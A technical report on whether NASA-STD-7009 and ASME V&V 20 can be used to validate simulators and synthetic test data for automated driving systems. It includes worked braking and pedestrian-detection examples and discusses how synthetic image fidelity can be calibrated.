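# Can NASA-STD-7009 and ASME V&V 20 Certify Simulated Tests of AI Driving Systems?

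## Simulated driving tests and the safety claim made for them

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a car without a human driver. Developers test such systems on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation. In a simulated test, a computer generates synthetic test data, which can be images, sensor readings or a whole traffic scene, and feeds it to the system under test. That system may be the complete driving system or one part of it, such as the object detector that finds pedestrians in camera images.

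How much a good result in simulation shows about safety on the road is disputed. In *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) try to adjust synthetic images so that a test without safety-critical failures "can provide a strong safety guarantee in real-world behavior". NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009, 2024) and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' (ASME) V&V 20, a standard for simulations of fluid flow and heat, offer ways to check the part of that claim that concerns the simulation. Neither organization wrote its standard with cars in mind. Certification, a formal decision by an authority or independent body that a driving system meets stated requirements, depends on several further steps between a simulated test without failures and a safe car.

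### Why developers test on synthetic data

Fatal crashes are too rare for road testing to measure quickly. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety agency, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025, or one death in about 91 million miles. The robotaxi company Waymo has one of the largest records of driverless travel, more than 200 million miles according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). At the national rate one would expect about two deaths over that distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average American driver would still have roughly one chance in nine of recording none, so even a spotless record on deaths would be weak evidence. (Waymo's streets are not the average American road either, which muddies the comparison further.)

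Most developers have far less mileage than that. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, points out that a new software version can require new evidence, so part of the mileage they have may no longer count. It also notes that road testing raises an ethical problem, because it exposes other people to the failures that testers hope to find.

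Simulation can also cover distance much faster than a test car. ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reported in *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* that in November 2026 the Chinese company Baidu launched a model that can generate up to 100,000 km of simulated driving a day for training its robotaxis. Baidu equates this with about three years of work for one test car with a safety driver, or some 90 km a day. The comparison covers only distance, so it does not establish how much a simulated kilometre is worth.

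Simulation can also cover events that a test fleet might not meet for decades. When Waymo (2026) introduced its own simulation model in February, the examples included a tornado, an elephant in the road and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way. Nobody can stage these events on demand, but an engineer can rerun a simulated one after every software update.

### A pedestrian at night

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a car travelling at up to 50 km/h must use its camera to detect a pedestrian crossing an urban road at night. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs EU approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles, requires a track test with a pedestrian dummy crossing the lane at 5 km/h if the vehicle could encounter that situation.

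At 50 km/h the car travels 13.9 metres every second. Suppose the brakes take hold half a second after the detector first detects the pedestrian, then slow the car by 6 metres per second every second. The car travels 7 metres before braking and 16 metres while braking, so to stop in time it must detect the pedestrian at least 23 metres away. If detection comes half a second too late, the car reaches the pedestrian at about 33 km/h. A useful test therefore has to show when the detector finds the pedestrian as well as whether it does.

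### Images, replays and closed loops

In the simplest test, the detector processes a single image. Engineers make a picture of a dark street with a pedestrian 25 metres ahead, and since they placed the pedestrian, they know exactly where the detector should draw its box. Even this test can mislead. Cheng and colleagues show a real photograph with six nearby cars, two of which the detector overlooks, though it finds both in the matching synthetic image. Those two cars are missed failures, cases in which the system fails in reality but passes the matching simulated test. A single image also can't show change over time, so this test can't cover the half second that decides the outcome at the crossing.

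A replay adds the passage of time by giving the system the frames of a recorded drive in order. Engineers log the system's steering and braking commands, but the commands do not affect the next frame. The European Commission calls this open-loop testing. In the night example, a replay can show when the system first detects the pedestrian. But if the system brakes early, the pedestrian in the recording still gets closer at the original speed.

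In closed-loop simulation, the driving system's commands affect what it sees next. If it brakes, the next image shows the street from where the slower car would be. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) compared closed-loop tests with tests on fixed data for neural networks that steer a car, and found that the tests on fixed data missed many of the safety violations that closed-loop tests revealed. One plausible reason is that a small steering error moves the car, which changes what the camera sees, which can lead to a larger error. With fixed data, a steering error doesn't change the next image, so errors can't build up in this way.

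*Making the World React Realistically* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) sorts simulators that learn from recorded driving into degrees of closed loop, according to what responds to the tested car. In the most limited simulators, only the camera's viewpoint changes, while every vehicle follows a prescribed path. Others let the tested car move by its own commands through traffic that ignores it. In the most complete, the traffic reacts to the car. A real pedestrian who sees headlights may stop, hurry or step back, so a simulated pedestrian who simply keeps walking makes the test different, perhaps easier or perhaps harder.

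Companies already draw conclusions about safety from closed-loop simulations. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a driving system that engineers trained in such a simulation. It concludes that the system's safety improved, based entirely on tests in 1,000 simulated scenes.

### Rendered simulators and learned scene generators

A rendered simulator computes each picture from an explicit description of the world, much as a video game does. Engineers build three-dimensional models of the street, the lamps, the parked cars and the pedestrian, and write equations for how light travels, how the camera responds and how the car moves. CARLA, a simulator widely used by researchers, works this way. Engineers can control everything in the scene, so they can dim one street lamp and run the same night again. Errors come from the models of the scene and the sensor. Lambertenghi and colleagues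 compare a real camera frame with a similar simulated one and mark four differences, in the look of the image, the vehicle model, the road markings and the road users. They say separate investigation is needed to determine whether any of these differences would change a test result.

A learned scene generator has no such parts list. It is a neural network that produces synthetic test data from patterns in recorded data, and developers often call it a "world model". Waymo built its generator on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can ask it in plain language to turn day into night, and it produces both camera images and readings for lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance). The survey *3D and 4D World Modeling* (2025) separates such generators from simulators that reconstruct a recorded drive as a three-dimensional scene. Hu and colleagues explain that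 reconstructions are faithful near the recording car's path but get worse away from it, because the recording holds no views from elsewhere, such as the far side of a parked van. Waymo reports that its generator stays realistic on routes far from the recorded one. Lambertenghi and colleagues are more cautious about learned simulators in general, since a good match with recordings does not establish a match once the car leaves the recorded path. Small details can also matter. Most reconstructed scenes freeze brake lights and indicators in fixed colours, and when Hu and colleagues made the lights follow each vehicle's intentions, the change affected the tested car's driving in a quarter of the scenarios.

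### The working vocabulary

Engineers use several everyday words in narrow senses, and this report mostly follows NASA's definitions. Verification means checking that a simulation follows its specification and computes its results correctly. If the specification puts a street lamp 8 metres up and makes its light fade with the square of the distance, verification confirms that the program does this. A simulator can pass that check and still represent a real street poorly, because the specification may be wrong.

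Validation means determining how accurately the simulation represents the real world for its intended use. A simulator that works well for testing lane-keeping at noon may be useless for testing with pedestrians after dark. Validation requires a referent, which is the data or knowledge against which engineers compare the simulation. Measurements of the real system make the best referent, but NASA also accepts a similar system or a more detailed simulation. For the night crossing, the ideal referent would be recordings from the same model of camera on a dark street, and daytime footage from another camera would be a poor substitute.

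Calibration means adjusting a simulation's parameters so that it agrees better with a referent, for instance by adding grain to simulated night images until they resemble real ones. It is easily confused with validation. A team that tunes its simulator to forty night recordings should expect good agreement with those forty, and needs new recordings to find out whether the agreement holds beyond them. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep evaluation data separate from calibration data.

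Each comparison uses one set of conditions, called a validation point, such as 40 km/h, a dry road, one working lamp and a pedestrian in a dark coat. The simulator's domain of validation is the whole region of conditions over which the simulation agrees with its referent. The car's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other conditions for which its makers designed it. This definition of the operational design domain follows the EU regulation of 2022, several of whose definitions the European Commission has since changed.

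### A credible simulator and a safe car

A credibility assessment is a structured grading of the evidence for trusting a simulation and its results. NASA defines credibility as "the quality to elicit belief or trust in M&S results", where M&S means models and simulations. This definition does not cover whether the simulated object works. Safety is a property of the car, and the European Commission ties it to "unreasonable risk", meaning a higher risk to occupants and other road users than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations.

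A simulator can be accurate even if the car tested in it is dangerous. For example, it might correctly show that the car fails to brake for one pedestrian in three. A safe car can also be tested in a simulator too crude to give useful results. The word "validation" makes the simulator's accuracy and the car's safety easier to confuse, because the EU regulation applies it to both the simulation model and the driving system. Only the former is validation in NASA's sense.

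Simulations must still be credible before their results can support a safety argument. According to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), test results have value as evidence in a safety case (the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe) only when accompanied by validation of the tools behind them, including the simulator and the methods for choosing scenarios. The European Commission treats the outcome of a credibility assessment as an "envelope" within which manufacturers may use a virtual tool. A draft UN regulation would also require manufacturers to show that virtual tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026), though governments have until the end of January 2027 to object (United Nations, 2026).

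### From no simulated failures to a safe road

The safety claim, written out in full, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The simulator has passed a credibility assessment.
2. Where engineers have validated it, simulated and real outcomes agree on safety.
3. The domain of validation covers the operational design domain.
4. Enough suitably chosen simulated tests showed no safety-critical failure.
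5. So such failures are acceptably rare on real roads.

Each step needs its own kind of evidence. The credibility assessment relies largely on documents showing how the team built and checked the simulator, where its data came from, how experienced its users are and how uncertain its results remain. The European Commission's scheme compares the level reached on each of these factors with the level required. Outsiders should be able to check the documents, which should cover the assembled simulation. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) reviews five approaches to credibility assessment and finds that they rely largely on self-reported information and suit stand-alone models. The night crossing, however, needs models of the street lighting, the camera, the brakes and the pedestrian working together.

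Checking whether a simulator agrees with reality on safety requires paired tests, in which engineers run the same scene in both and compare the outcomes. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disagreement. A simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence, because the car passes in simulation but fails on the road, while a harder one produces false alarms that waste engineers' time. The survey recommends reporting both kinds in a full table of passes and failures. For the night crossing, a team would drive the real car towards a dummy on a dark track, varying the speed and the dummy's coat, and then repeat each run in simulation. Some of the real runs have to fail, because if the car always detects the dummy on the track, the team can't learn whether the simulator would reproduce a missed detection.

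The domain of validation and the operational design domain can be compared only if both are written down in the same terms (speed, rain, lamp spacing, oncoming headlights, clothing). Trust in the simulator also needs to be justified for conditions between the validation points, with a stronger justification for conditions beyond them.

A clean test record requires a definition of failure set in advance, the number of tests, and an explanation of how the team chose them. Scenes that engineers pick to provoke failures are good for finding faults, but, as Lambertenghi and colleagues note, they do not directly show how often such scenes occur in traffic. Tests that share a modelling error, such as a simulated camera that performs slightly too well in the dark, are not independent evidence, even if there are ten thousand of them.

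To support the conclusion, someone has to put a number on "acceptably rare", estimate how often the car will meet a pedestrian crossing in the dark, and estimate the miss rate, which is the share of real failures that the matching simulated tests do not show. If the car is being compared with human drivers, the appropriate figure is the rate at which they hit pedestrians on similar streets at night, not the national average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which covers every kind of road at every hour.

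## How ASME V&V 20 measures a simulation's error

V&V 20 estimates how far a simulation is from reality under one set of conditions, as a number with a unit such as degrees or metres, whereas NASA-STD-7009 grades the evidence for a simulation on ordered levels, such as 0 to 4 for validation. Coleman's *An Overview of ASME V&V 20* traces the method to a US Navy research programme of 1996 to 2000 on whether designers of the next naval vessels could rely on flow simulations. Coleman, who later chaired the committee behind the standard, assessed simulations with the same concepts of error and uncertainty that experimenters already used for their instruments.

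ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009) works through the example of a finned-tube heat exchanger. ASME (2010) described the standard's scope as ranging from steady one-dimensional flow to turbulent, chemically reacting three-dimensional flow. The 2009 text is still current. ASME reaffirmed it in 2021 and now also calls it VVUQ 20, where UQ stands for "uncertainty quantification". A supplement, ASME's *Multivariate Metric for Validation* (2024), combines comparisons made for several quantities, places or times into one overall measure.

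### Separating the model's error from the others

Coleman uses "error" to mean the signed difference between a value and the true value. An uncertainty is an estimate of how large an unknown error might be. A standard uncertainty, written u, estimates the standard deviation of the distribution that the error comes from.

Engineers carry out an experiment and then simulate that same experiment. Call the true value of the quantity of interest T. The measured value D differs from it by a measurement error:

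D = T + δ_D

The simulated value S can be wrong for three reasons. The equations may misrepresent the world (δ_model), the inputs may be off (δ_input), and the computer may solve the equations only approximately (δ_num):

S = T + δ_model + δ_input + δ_num

Subtracting one from the other removes T, which nobody knows:

E = S − D = δ_model + (δ_input + δ_num − δ_D)

Engineers can observe E, the comparison error, directly. They want δ_model. They can't calculate the bracket, but they can estimate its likely size, the validation uncertainty u_val. If the three errors in it are independent, their variances add:

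u_val² = u_num² + u_input² + u_D²

The model error should then lie within E ± u_val, but how often it does depends on the shape of the error distribution. For a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, E ± u_val covers about 68% of cases, and covering 95% takes about E ± 2u_val. If no shape is assumed, only rough conclusions are possible, according to Coleman. If E is much larger than u_val, the model error is probably close to E. If E is smaller than u_val, the model error is probably no larger than the other errors combined, and the experiment can't determine it more precisely.

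The simple sum is strictly correct only if the simulation and the measurement share no variables. Suppose engineers calculate a car's stopping distance by adding up readings from its wheel-speed sensor, and also use the sensor's first reading as the simulation's starting speed. If the sensor reads 1% high, D rises by 1%, while S, which depends on the square of the speed, rises by 2%. The errors partly cancel, leaving 1% in E. Applying the simple formula, as if the errors were unrelated, would give 2.2%. V&V 20 has longer formulas for such cases.

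### Stopping from 50 km/h

A test car on a dry track brakes from 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. The simulation assumes a constant deceleration of 7 metres per second squared. The simulated braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, which gives S = 13.8 m. On the track, the car stops in D = 14.3 m. So E is −0.5 m, which means the simulated car stops in half a metre less than the real one.

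Suppose the measured distance has a standard uncertainty of 0.3 m. To find u_input, engineers multiply the uncertainty of each input by the sensitivity of the result to it, then add the squares. At this speed, an extra 0.1 m/s adds 0.2 m to the simulated distance, and a deceleration lower by 0.18 m/s² adds about 0.35 m. If those are the uncertainties of the two inputs, u_input is 0.4 m. Take u_num as 0.05 m. Then

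u_val = √(0.05² + 0.4² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.5 m

and the model error lies between about −1.0 m and 0. For 95% confidence with Gaussian errors, the interval widens to between −1.5 and +0.5 m, which includes the possibility that the model has no error at all.

The sum also shows where more work would help. Removing the numerical error entirely would change almost nothing, whereas halving u_input would bring u_val below 0.4 m. One possible explanation for the missing half metre is that real brakes take a moment to build up force, which the formula leaves out. At 13.9 metres per second, a delay of 0.04 seconds would account for the difference.

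### Checking the code, then the calculation

Estimating u_num takes two kinds of verification, neither of which uses measurements. *Verification and validation for marine applications of CFD* (Eça and Hoekstra, 2013) explains both for ship flows simulated with computational fluid dynamics (CFD).

Code verification tests whether a program solves its equations correctly by comparing its output with a known exact answer, which for the braking problem is 13.78 m. Suppose the program moves the car forward in short time steps and uses the speed at the start of each step for the whole step. Because the car is slowing down, the program moves it slightly too far each time. Steps of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 seconds give braking distances of 14.47, 14.12 and 13.95 m. Each halving of the step halves the error, as expected in theory for this method. If the error shrank more slowly, the engineers would suspect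 a bug.

Realistic flow equations rarely have exact solutions, so engineers manufacture them. They choose a solution, which need not be physically possible, substitute it into the equations, and add the term needed to make the equations balance. Then they check whether the program recovers the chosen solution. Eça and Hoekstra did this with two ship-flow programs on grids from 50 × 50 to 800 × 800 cells. In both programs, the error in velocity fell at the theoretical rate as the grid became finer. Code verification needs repeating only when the code changes.

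Solution verification estimates the numerical error of one particular calculation whose exact answer is unknown, so ideally engineers repeat it for every calculation. They run the problem on successively finer grids, or with shorter time steps, and fit the results to

φ_i = φ_0 + α·h_i^p

Here φ_i is the result at step or cell size h_i, φ_0 is the estimated result at size zero, α is a constant, and p is the rate at which the error shrinks. Three runs determine the three unknowns, and a fourth is needed to check them. In the braking example, successive results differ by 0.35 m and then 0.17 m. The differences halve, so p is 1, and extrapolating gives 13.78 m without using the exact formula.

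Eça and Hoekstra then multiply the estimated error by a safety factor of 1.25 if the results converge in an orderly way and 3 if they don't. With a time step of 0.01 seconds, the braking error is about 0.07 m. Multiplying by 1.25 gives a 95% bound of 0.09 m, which corresponds to a standard uncertainty just under the 0.05 m used above.

Skipping this step can make a simulation look more accurate than it is. With a time step of 0.075 seconds, the braking program gives 14.3 m, exactly matching the track result, because its numerical error happens to cancel the model's error. Eça and Hoekstra saw how easily this could happen when they simulated a tanker. One dimensionless component of the hull's resistance ranged from 0.0007 to 0.0017 depending on the grid and the numerical scheme, even though every series of grids was converging on the same value. They remark in a footnote that a careless engineer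 hoping to match an experiment would very probably succeed.

### How close is close enough?

V&V 20 does not specify how much error is acceptable in a simulation. *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2022) explains that validation under the standard estimates the model error "without regard to the assessment satisfying validation requirements". Whoever uses the simulation has to set those requirements separately. V&V 20's meaning of validation is therefore narrower than NASA's, which refers to the simulation's intended use.

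The braking result shows why the two questions need separate answers. An error of up to a metre may not matter to a team comparing two brake designs. But suppose the car in a simulated emergency stop halts half a metre from a pedestrian. If the real car needs one more metre, it hits the pedestrian at almost 10 km/h. A team might therefore require the model error to stay within one metre. The braking simulation barely meets that requirement if the team uses E ± u_val, but fails it at 95% confidence.

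Calling a model validated whenever E is smaller than u_val rewards poor work, because numerical error increases u_val. Eça and Hoekstra give an example from a workshop in Lisbon, where several groups simulated flow over a step and predicted where it would reattach to the floor, which in the experiment was 6.26 step heights downstream. Two groups used the same turbulence model and missed by similar amounts, 0.71 and 0.79 step heights. Their validation uncertainties were 1.36 and 0.10, assuming exact inputs, and the difference came entirely from numerical error. Only the group with the cruder calculation had an E smaller than its u_val. Eça and Hoekstra also point out that a code cannot be validated as a whole, because each result applies to one problem and one quantity.

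ASME's scope statement also limits the standard to specified variables at a specified validation point, where engineers have simulated the conditions of an actual experiment. The standard doesn't cover accuracy under any other conditions, even those between two validation points, and leaves that to engineers' judgment about the kind of problem at hand. The braking test therefore gives an error for 50 km/h on that dry track, and V&V 20 provides no way to use that result to estimate the error at 70 km/h in the rain. In *Estimating Modeling Errors at an Application Point Using Regression*, Peltier, Ghia and colleagues, who work on the standard, describe a supplement being developed to fill this gap.

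### Vehicle dynamics fit well

V&V 20 suits at least one part of a driving simulator, the model of how the car moves. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026) simulated an autonomous race car that had reached 267 km/h at Monza. Their model has 35 variables for the state of the car, including its suspension and tyres, and an equation for how quickly each changes. They compared the simulated car with a recorded lap, mainly by the largest sideways distance between the car and its planned path. They write that no standardized procedure exists for validating such models. Their study still has nearly everything that V&V 20 requires.

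S would be the largest sideways deviation in the simulation, and D would be the largest on the real lap. The accuracy of the car's positioning system would determine u_D. To estimate u_num, the team could rerun the simulated lap with time steps shorter than the 0.8 milliseconds they used, which let the simulation run reliably in real time. They have already done some of the work for u_input, since two of their model variants reduce tyre grip and downforce by 10% to show how much such parameters matter.

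Sagmeister and colleagues had no data on the tyres or the exact suspension geometry, so they calibrated those parameters, adjusting them until the simulated car behaved like the recorded one. If the same recording is then used as D, the simulation and the measurement are no longer independent, E comes out too small, and the simple formula for u_val doesn't apply. Taking D from a lap that wasn't used for calibration would solve this.

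Rendered camera images are harder but still manageable in principle. A renderer has governing equations, which describe how light travels through the scene, and tracing more light paths for each pixel brings it closer to their solution. Many fast renderers take shortcuts, so more computing doesn't bring them to the right answer, and the remaining difference is part of the model error. Combining the simulation's parts adds another problem. *A taxonomy for quality in simulation-based development and testing* (2021) reports that researchers had validated vehicle dynamics models statistically and adapted the method to sensor models, but it found no established methods for validating the mechanisms that couple simulation models to each other.

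### What would u_num mean for a learned scene generator?

A learned scene generator has no equation for a street lamp or a pedestrian, but numerical error still has some meaning for one common type, the diffusion model.

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to real images and having a neural network learn how to remove it. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Bevler and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Deterministic and Stochastic Diffusion-Model Samplers*, write the deterministic version of this as a differential equation:

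dx/dt = ½ ∇log p(x)

In this equation, x stands for all the pixel values, and p is the probability of that image among images with the current amount of noise. The right-hand side, apart from the factor of one half, is called the "score", and it points from the current image towards more probable ones. Nobody knows the true score for street scenes, so the program uses the network's estimate. It updates the image in steps of size h, using the same simple method that the braking program used for the car.

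The sampler therefore has an equation to solve and a step size, h, to refine. Bevler and Bach show that, with the true score, the error added in one simple step shrinks with h², and with h³ for a more refined stepping method. Code verification is also possible, because the exact score is known for some artificial distributions. To verify a single image, a team could generate the night crossing from the same starting noise with 25, 50, 100 and 200 steps, and run the detector on each version. If the sampler adds fresh noise along the way, the runs would have to share that noise too. *Forward-Value Discretization* (2026) uses this kind of comparison with the exact solution to define how fast a sampler converges, and treats image quality separately. If the detector's output settles as the number of steps grows, the remaining variation gives a usable u_num.

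However, it covers only a small part of what can go wrong. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) gives a bound on the distance between the images a diffusion model generates and the real ones. Up to a constant factor, it is

A·e^(−T) + (L√(dh) + L·m₂·h)·√T + ε₀·√T

The first term is the error from starting with pure noise, and it shrinks as the noising time T grows. The middle term is the discretization error, where d is the number of dimensions of the data and L and m₂ describe the score and the data. The last term comes from ε₀, the network's error in estimating the score. Only the middle term contains h, so taking ten times as many steps doesn't change ε₀. If the network has learned to make dark coats too reflective, they will still look too bright in a perfectly converged image.

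It makes sense to count ε₀ as model error if "the model" means the trained network. Then u_num is small and well defined, and all other error has to show up in E, when the simulation is compared with real scenes. But "the model" could also mean the true distribution of camera images, which the network only approximates. The training error is then numerical, and u_num would have to include it. A refinement study would need more training data and larger networks, and there is no dependable way to do one. Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, explain why in the related case of networks that predict physical systems. Neural networks generally have no known rate of convergence, there is no general rule for enlarging them as the data grow, and their error often stops falling because training gets stuck. They recommend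 retraining with different data samples and random starting points and reporting how much the results vary. This measures how repeatable the training is, but it would not reveal a fault that all the retrained networks share.

The first reading seems more practical because it limits u_num to something engineers can calculate. But it needs a plain label, because a small u_num for a generated image shows that the program computed the network's output accurately, which is a much weaker finding than a small u_num for a braking equation derived from physics.

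Even this limited check may fail for the generators that developers most want to use. Closed-loop tests need images quickly, which favors generators that take only a few steps. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) describes generation in a few steps as controlling numerical error with a deliberately coarse step size. Some networks are trained to produce good images at that coarse step size, so adding steps may not make their output converge. Other generators predict a video piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text, and have no step size to refine.

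The portfolio that ASME (2026) published in March includes no machine-learning standard, and it recommends V&V 20 and related standards to the car industry for structural and crash simulations. An ASME subcommittee is still working on a credibility framework for machine-learned models. Kaizer's *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* proposes a version for models that predict physical values, which would suit a learned tyre model better than one that generates a street.

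### Subtracting a miss from a hit

V&V 20 is also hard to apply when the system under test has a yes-or-no output. If a detected pedestrian counts as 1 and a missed one as 0, E is 1 when the detector succeeds in simulation but fails on the track, and 0 when the outcomes match. E can be calculated this way, but u_val is unreliable because its u_input term depends on how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and a yes-or-no output usually doesn't change at all. The formula then gives an input uncertainty of zero, even in a scene where a lamp 2% dimmer would make the detector miss the pedestrian.

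V&V 20 also allows engineers to vary the inputs at random and see how the output spreads, but for a detector this produces a percentage of hits, which is a different quantity from a single hit or miss. According to *Relationships between ASME VV 10 & 20, AIAA CFD, and Real Space* (Romero, 2020), the standard emphasizes deterministic systems with a single number as output.

The best reply is to measure a number, such as how far away the pedestrian at the night crossing is when the detector first finds them. Suppose that distance is 27 m in simulation and 24 m on the track, with a u_val of 1.5 m. The car in the earlier example needed 23 m, so both runs pass and a hit-or-miss comparison shows perfect agreement. But the simulation overstates the detection distance by 1.5 to 4.5 m. If it then gave 25 m for a darker street, the team would have reason to worry, because a similar error could put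 the real distance below 23 m. Under V&V 20, though, they could not simply subtract 3 m from that result.

For the whole car, the equivalent is the minimum gap between car and pedestrian. This gap depends on everything from the camera to the brakes, so errors in different parts can cancel out. If the simulated detector finds the pedestrian two metres too early and the simulated brakes take two metres too long to stop the car, the gap will be correct, but it may be wrong on a wet road. Also measuring detection and braking separately would reveal both errors, and the 2024 supplement offers a way to assess several such quantities together.

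Distances still don't capture some of the worst cases. If the detector never finds the pedestrian, there is no detection distance to compare, and dropping those runs would remove the failures that matter most. A detector may also find a pedestrian at 30 m, lose them at 25 m and find them again at 15 m, so the team has to decide in advance what counts as detection. In a collision, the gap between car and pedestrian is zero at any impact speed, so it can't distinguish a 5 km/h impact from a 50 km/h one.

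Comparing averages can also miss failures. Suppose detection distances average 30 m both in simulation and on the track, but the standard deviation is 2 m in simulation and 5 m on the track. The difference in means is zero, yet if the distances follow a bell curve, the real detector is too late (under 23 m) in about 8% of runs and the simulated one in about 0.02%. Romero favours comparing percentiles for questions about safety margins. Here that comparison reveals the difference, because the distance that 95% of runs exceed is 26.7 m in simulation and 21.8 m on the track.

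ASME's standard for solid mechanics, V&V 10, instead uses the area between the two cumulative distribution curves, which is 2.4 m for these detection distances. But *On the Application of the Area Metric to Validation Exercises* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2022) found that if the means differ even modestly, the area can measure little more than that difference and barely reflect any difference in shape. The paper proposes adding a separate term for shape.

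### Comparing failure probabilities

A team can also keep the hits and misses and compare how often each occurs in simulation and on the track. Romero notes that Eça and others have extended the S − D method to statistics such as means and percentiles, and a failure rate is the mean of a series of ones and zeros. Suppose the real car fails in 4 of 40 runs at the crossing, or 10%, and the simulated car fails in 80 of 4,000, or 2%. E is then −8 percentage points. The small number of track runs alone gives a standard uncertainty of 4.7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −17 to +1. The simulator appears to understate the failure rate fivefold, but the interval includes zero, so the test can't rule out that the simulator is accurate. Running another million simulations would barely narrow the interval, because most of the sampling uncertainty comes from the track runs. Lambertenghi and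 colleagues also observe that repetition reduces sampling uncertainty but doesn't remove systematic modelling errors.

The formula breaks down when there are very few failures. If the real car passes all 40 runs, the usual estimate of u_D is zero, as if the team had measured the failure rate perfectly. But a car that fails 7% of the time would pass 40 runs in a row about once in 18 attempts. Romero warns that the u_val formula may be unreliable with sparse data, particularly where only a one-sided bound makes sense. Failure data from a safe car will be sparse almost by definition.

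Equal failure rates also don't show that the same tests failed. If a car is tested in 100 different night scenes, each run on the track and in simulation, and fails five on the track and five in simulation, E is zero. But if no scene is in both groups of five, the simulator has missed every real failure, and its miss rate is 100%.

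## Fidelity and calibration of synthetic test images

Failure rates can agree even when the failures differ, so some researchers compare simulation with reality one image at a time. Cheng and colleagues did this for camera images. Their paper is the source of the claim that a failure-free test on synthetic data can give a strong guarantee about real roads. They define four ways a synthetic image can be faithful to reality, and propose adjusting the images to improve the one that concerns safety.

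### Four kinds of fidelity

All four definitions start from a scene description d, a list of attributes and values such as one pedestrian, 25 metres ahead, no rain. A generator turns d into a synthetic image s. R(d) is the set of all real images that match d. This set is infinite because d does not specify details such as the pedestrian's posture, the parked cars or the dirt on the lens. Engineers only ever have a few photographs from this set. The detector f produces the output f(s) for the image s. The symbol ∃ means "there exists".

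Input-value fidelity requires the synthetic image to resemble some matching real image r, pixel by pixel:

∃ r ∈ R(d): D_in(s, r) ≤ ε_in

Here D_in measures the distance between two images, and ε_in is the largest distance allowed.

Latent-feature fidelity concerns what happens inside the network. A neural network processes an image in layers, and f_l(s) is the list of numbers that layer l computes from s. These numbers must be close for every layer that the engineers choose to compare:

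∃ r ∈ R(d): D_lat(f_l(s), f_l(r)) ≤ ε_lat for each chosen layer l

Output-value fidelity compares only the final outputs, which for a detector are boxes around objects and a confidence score for each:

∃ r ∈ R(d): D_out(f(s), f(r)) ≤ ε_out

Safety-aware fidelity ignores any difference that has no bearing on safety. The detector's output is first translated back into the language of the scene description. Then only those attributes remain for which a wrong perception could cause harm. If safe(f(s), d) stands for what is left, the condition is

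∃ r ∈ R(d): safe(f(s), d) = safe(f(r), d)

Cheng and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system in the rain, with one car close ahead and another far away. Suppose the detector misses both cars in a photograph but only the far one in the synthetic image. The results differ on the near car, so this photograph can't be used to show that the synthetic image is faithful. If the detector misses the near car in both images, the results match, so a synthetic image can be faithful because it reproduces a dangerous mistake.

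Cheng and colleagues present safety-aware fidelity as a relaxation of output-value fidelity, which makes sense for distant cars. But similar outputs don't always lead to the same safety result. If a detector reports only objects with a confidence above 0.5, it will detect a pedestrian who scores 0.52 in the synthetic image and miss the same pedestrian at 0.48 in the photograph. The tolerance ε_out would have to be small enough to rule out such cases. They also assume that a car that perceives the same safety-relevant attributes in both images will make the same decision, and they acknowledge that they haven't defined "safety concerns" precisely.

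### Why a photorealistic image can mislead a network

It seems natural to think that if a synthetic image looks enough like a photograph, the detector will treat it like one. Cheng and colleagues prove a lemma that states when this is true. It needs one extra assumption, that the network is locally robust around s. This means that any image x closer to s than some radius ε_r produces nearly the same output:

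if D_in(s, x) < ε_r, then D_out(f(s), f(x)) < ε_out

Now suppose that s has input-value fidelity with a tolerance ε_in smaller than ε_r. By definition, there is a matching real image r with D_in(s, r) ≤ ε_in. Since ε_in is smaller than ε_r, this r lies inside the robust region, so D_out(f(s), f(r)) < ε_out. The same photograph r therefore shows that s has output-value fidelity as well, which completes the proof. (The paper also allows ε_in to equal ε_r. In that case r could lie exactly on the edge of the region, which the robustness assumption doesn't cover, but requiring ε_in to be strictly smaller fixes this.)

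The smaller the radius, the less useful the lemma, and for neural networks the radius can be tiny. Researchers have long known of adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a network's output. If such a change can make a detector miss a pedestrian, a rendered street that looks right to an engineer may still be well outside the robust region. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a photorealistic image is guaranteed to work like a real one only if the pixel difference between them stays within the local robustness bound.

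Similar features in the middle of the network don't guarantee similar outputs either, because the remaining layers can amplify a small difference. The lemma also works in only one direction. A crude image might still get the same response from the detector as a photograph, so engineers who try to make images more realistic may be spending effort on details that don't affect the test.

### Ninety photographs and 125 filter settings

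To calibrate a generator, Cheng and colleagues leave it as it is and add a filter that changes its finished images. Engineers can then use a commercial simulator whose workings they don't know. If C_θ is the filter with settings θ, the aim is to find the settings that minimize

Σ loss( safe(f(r), d), safe(f(C_θ(s)), d) )

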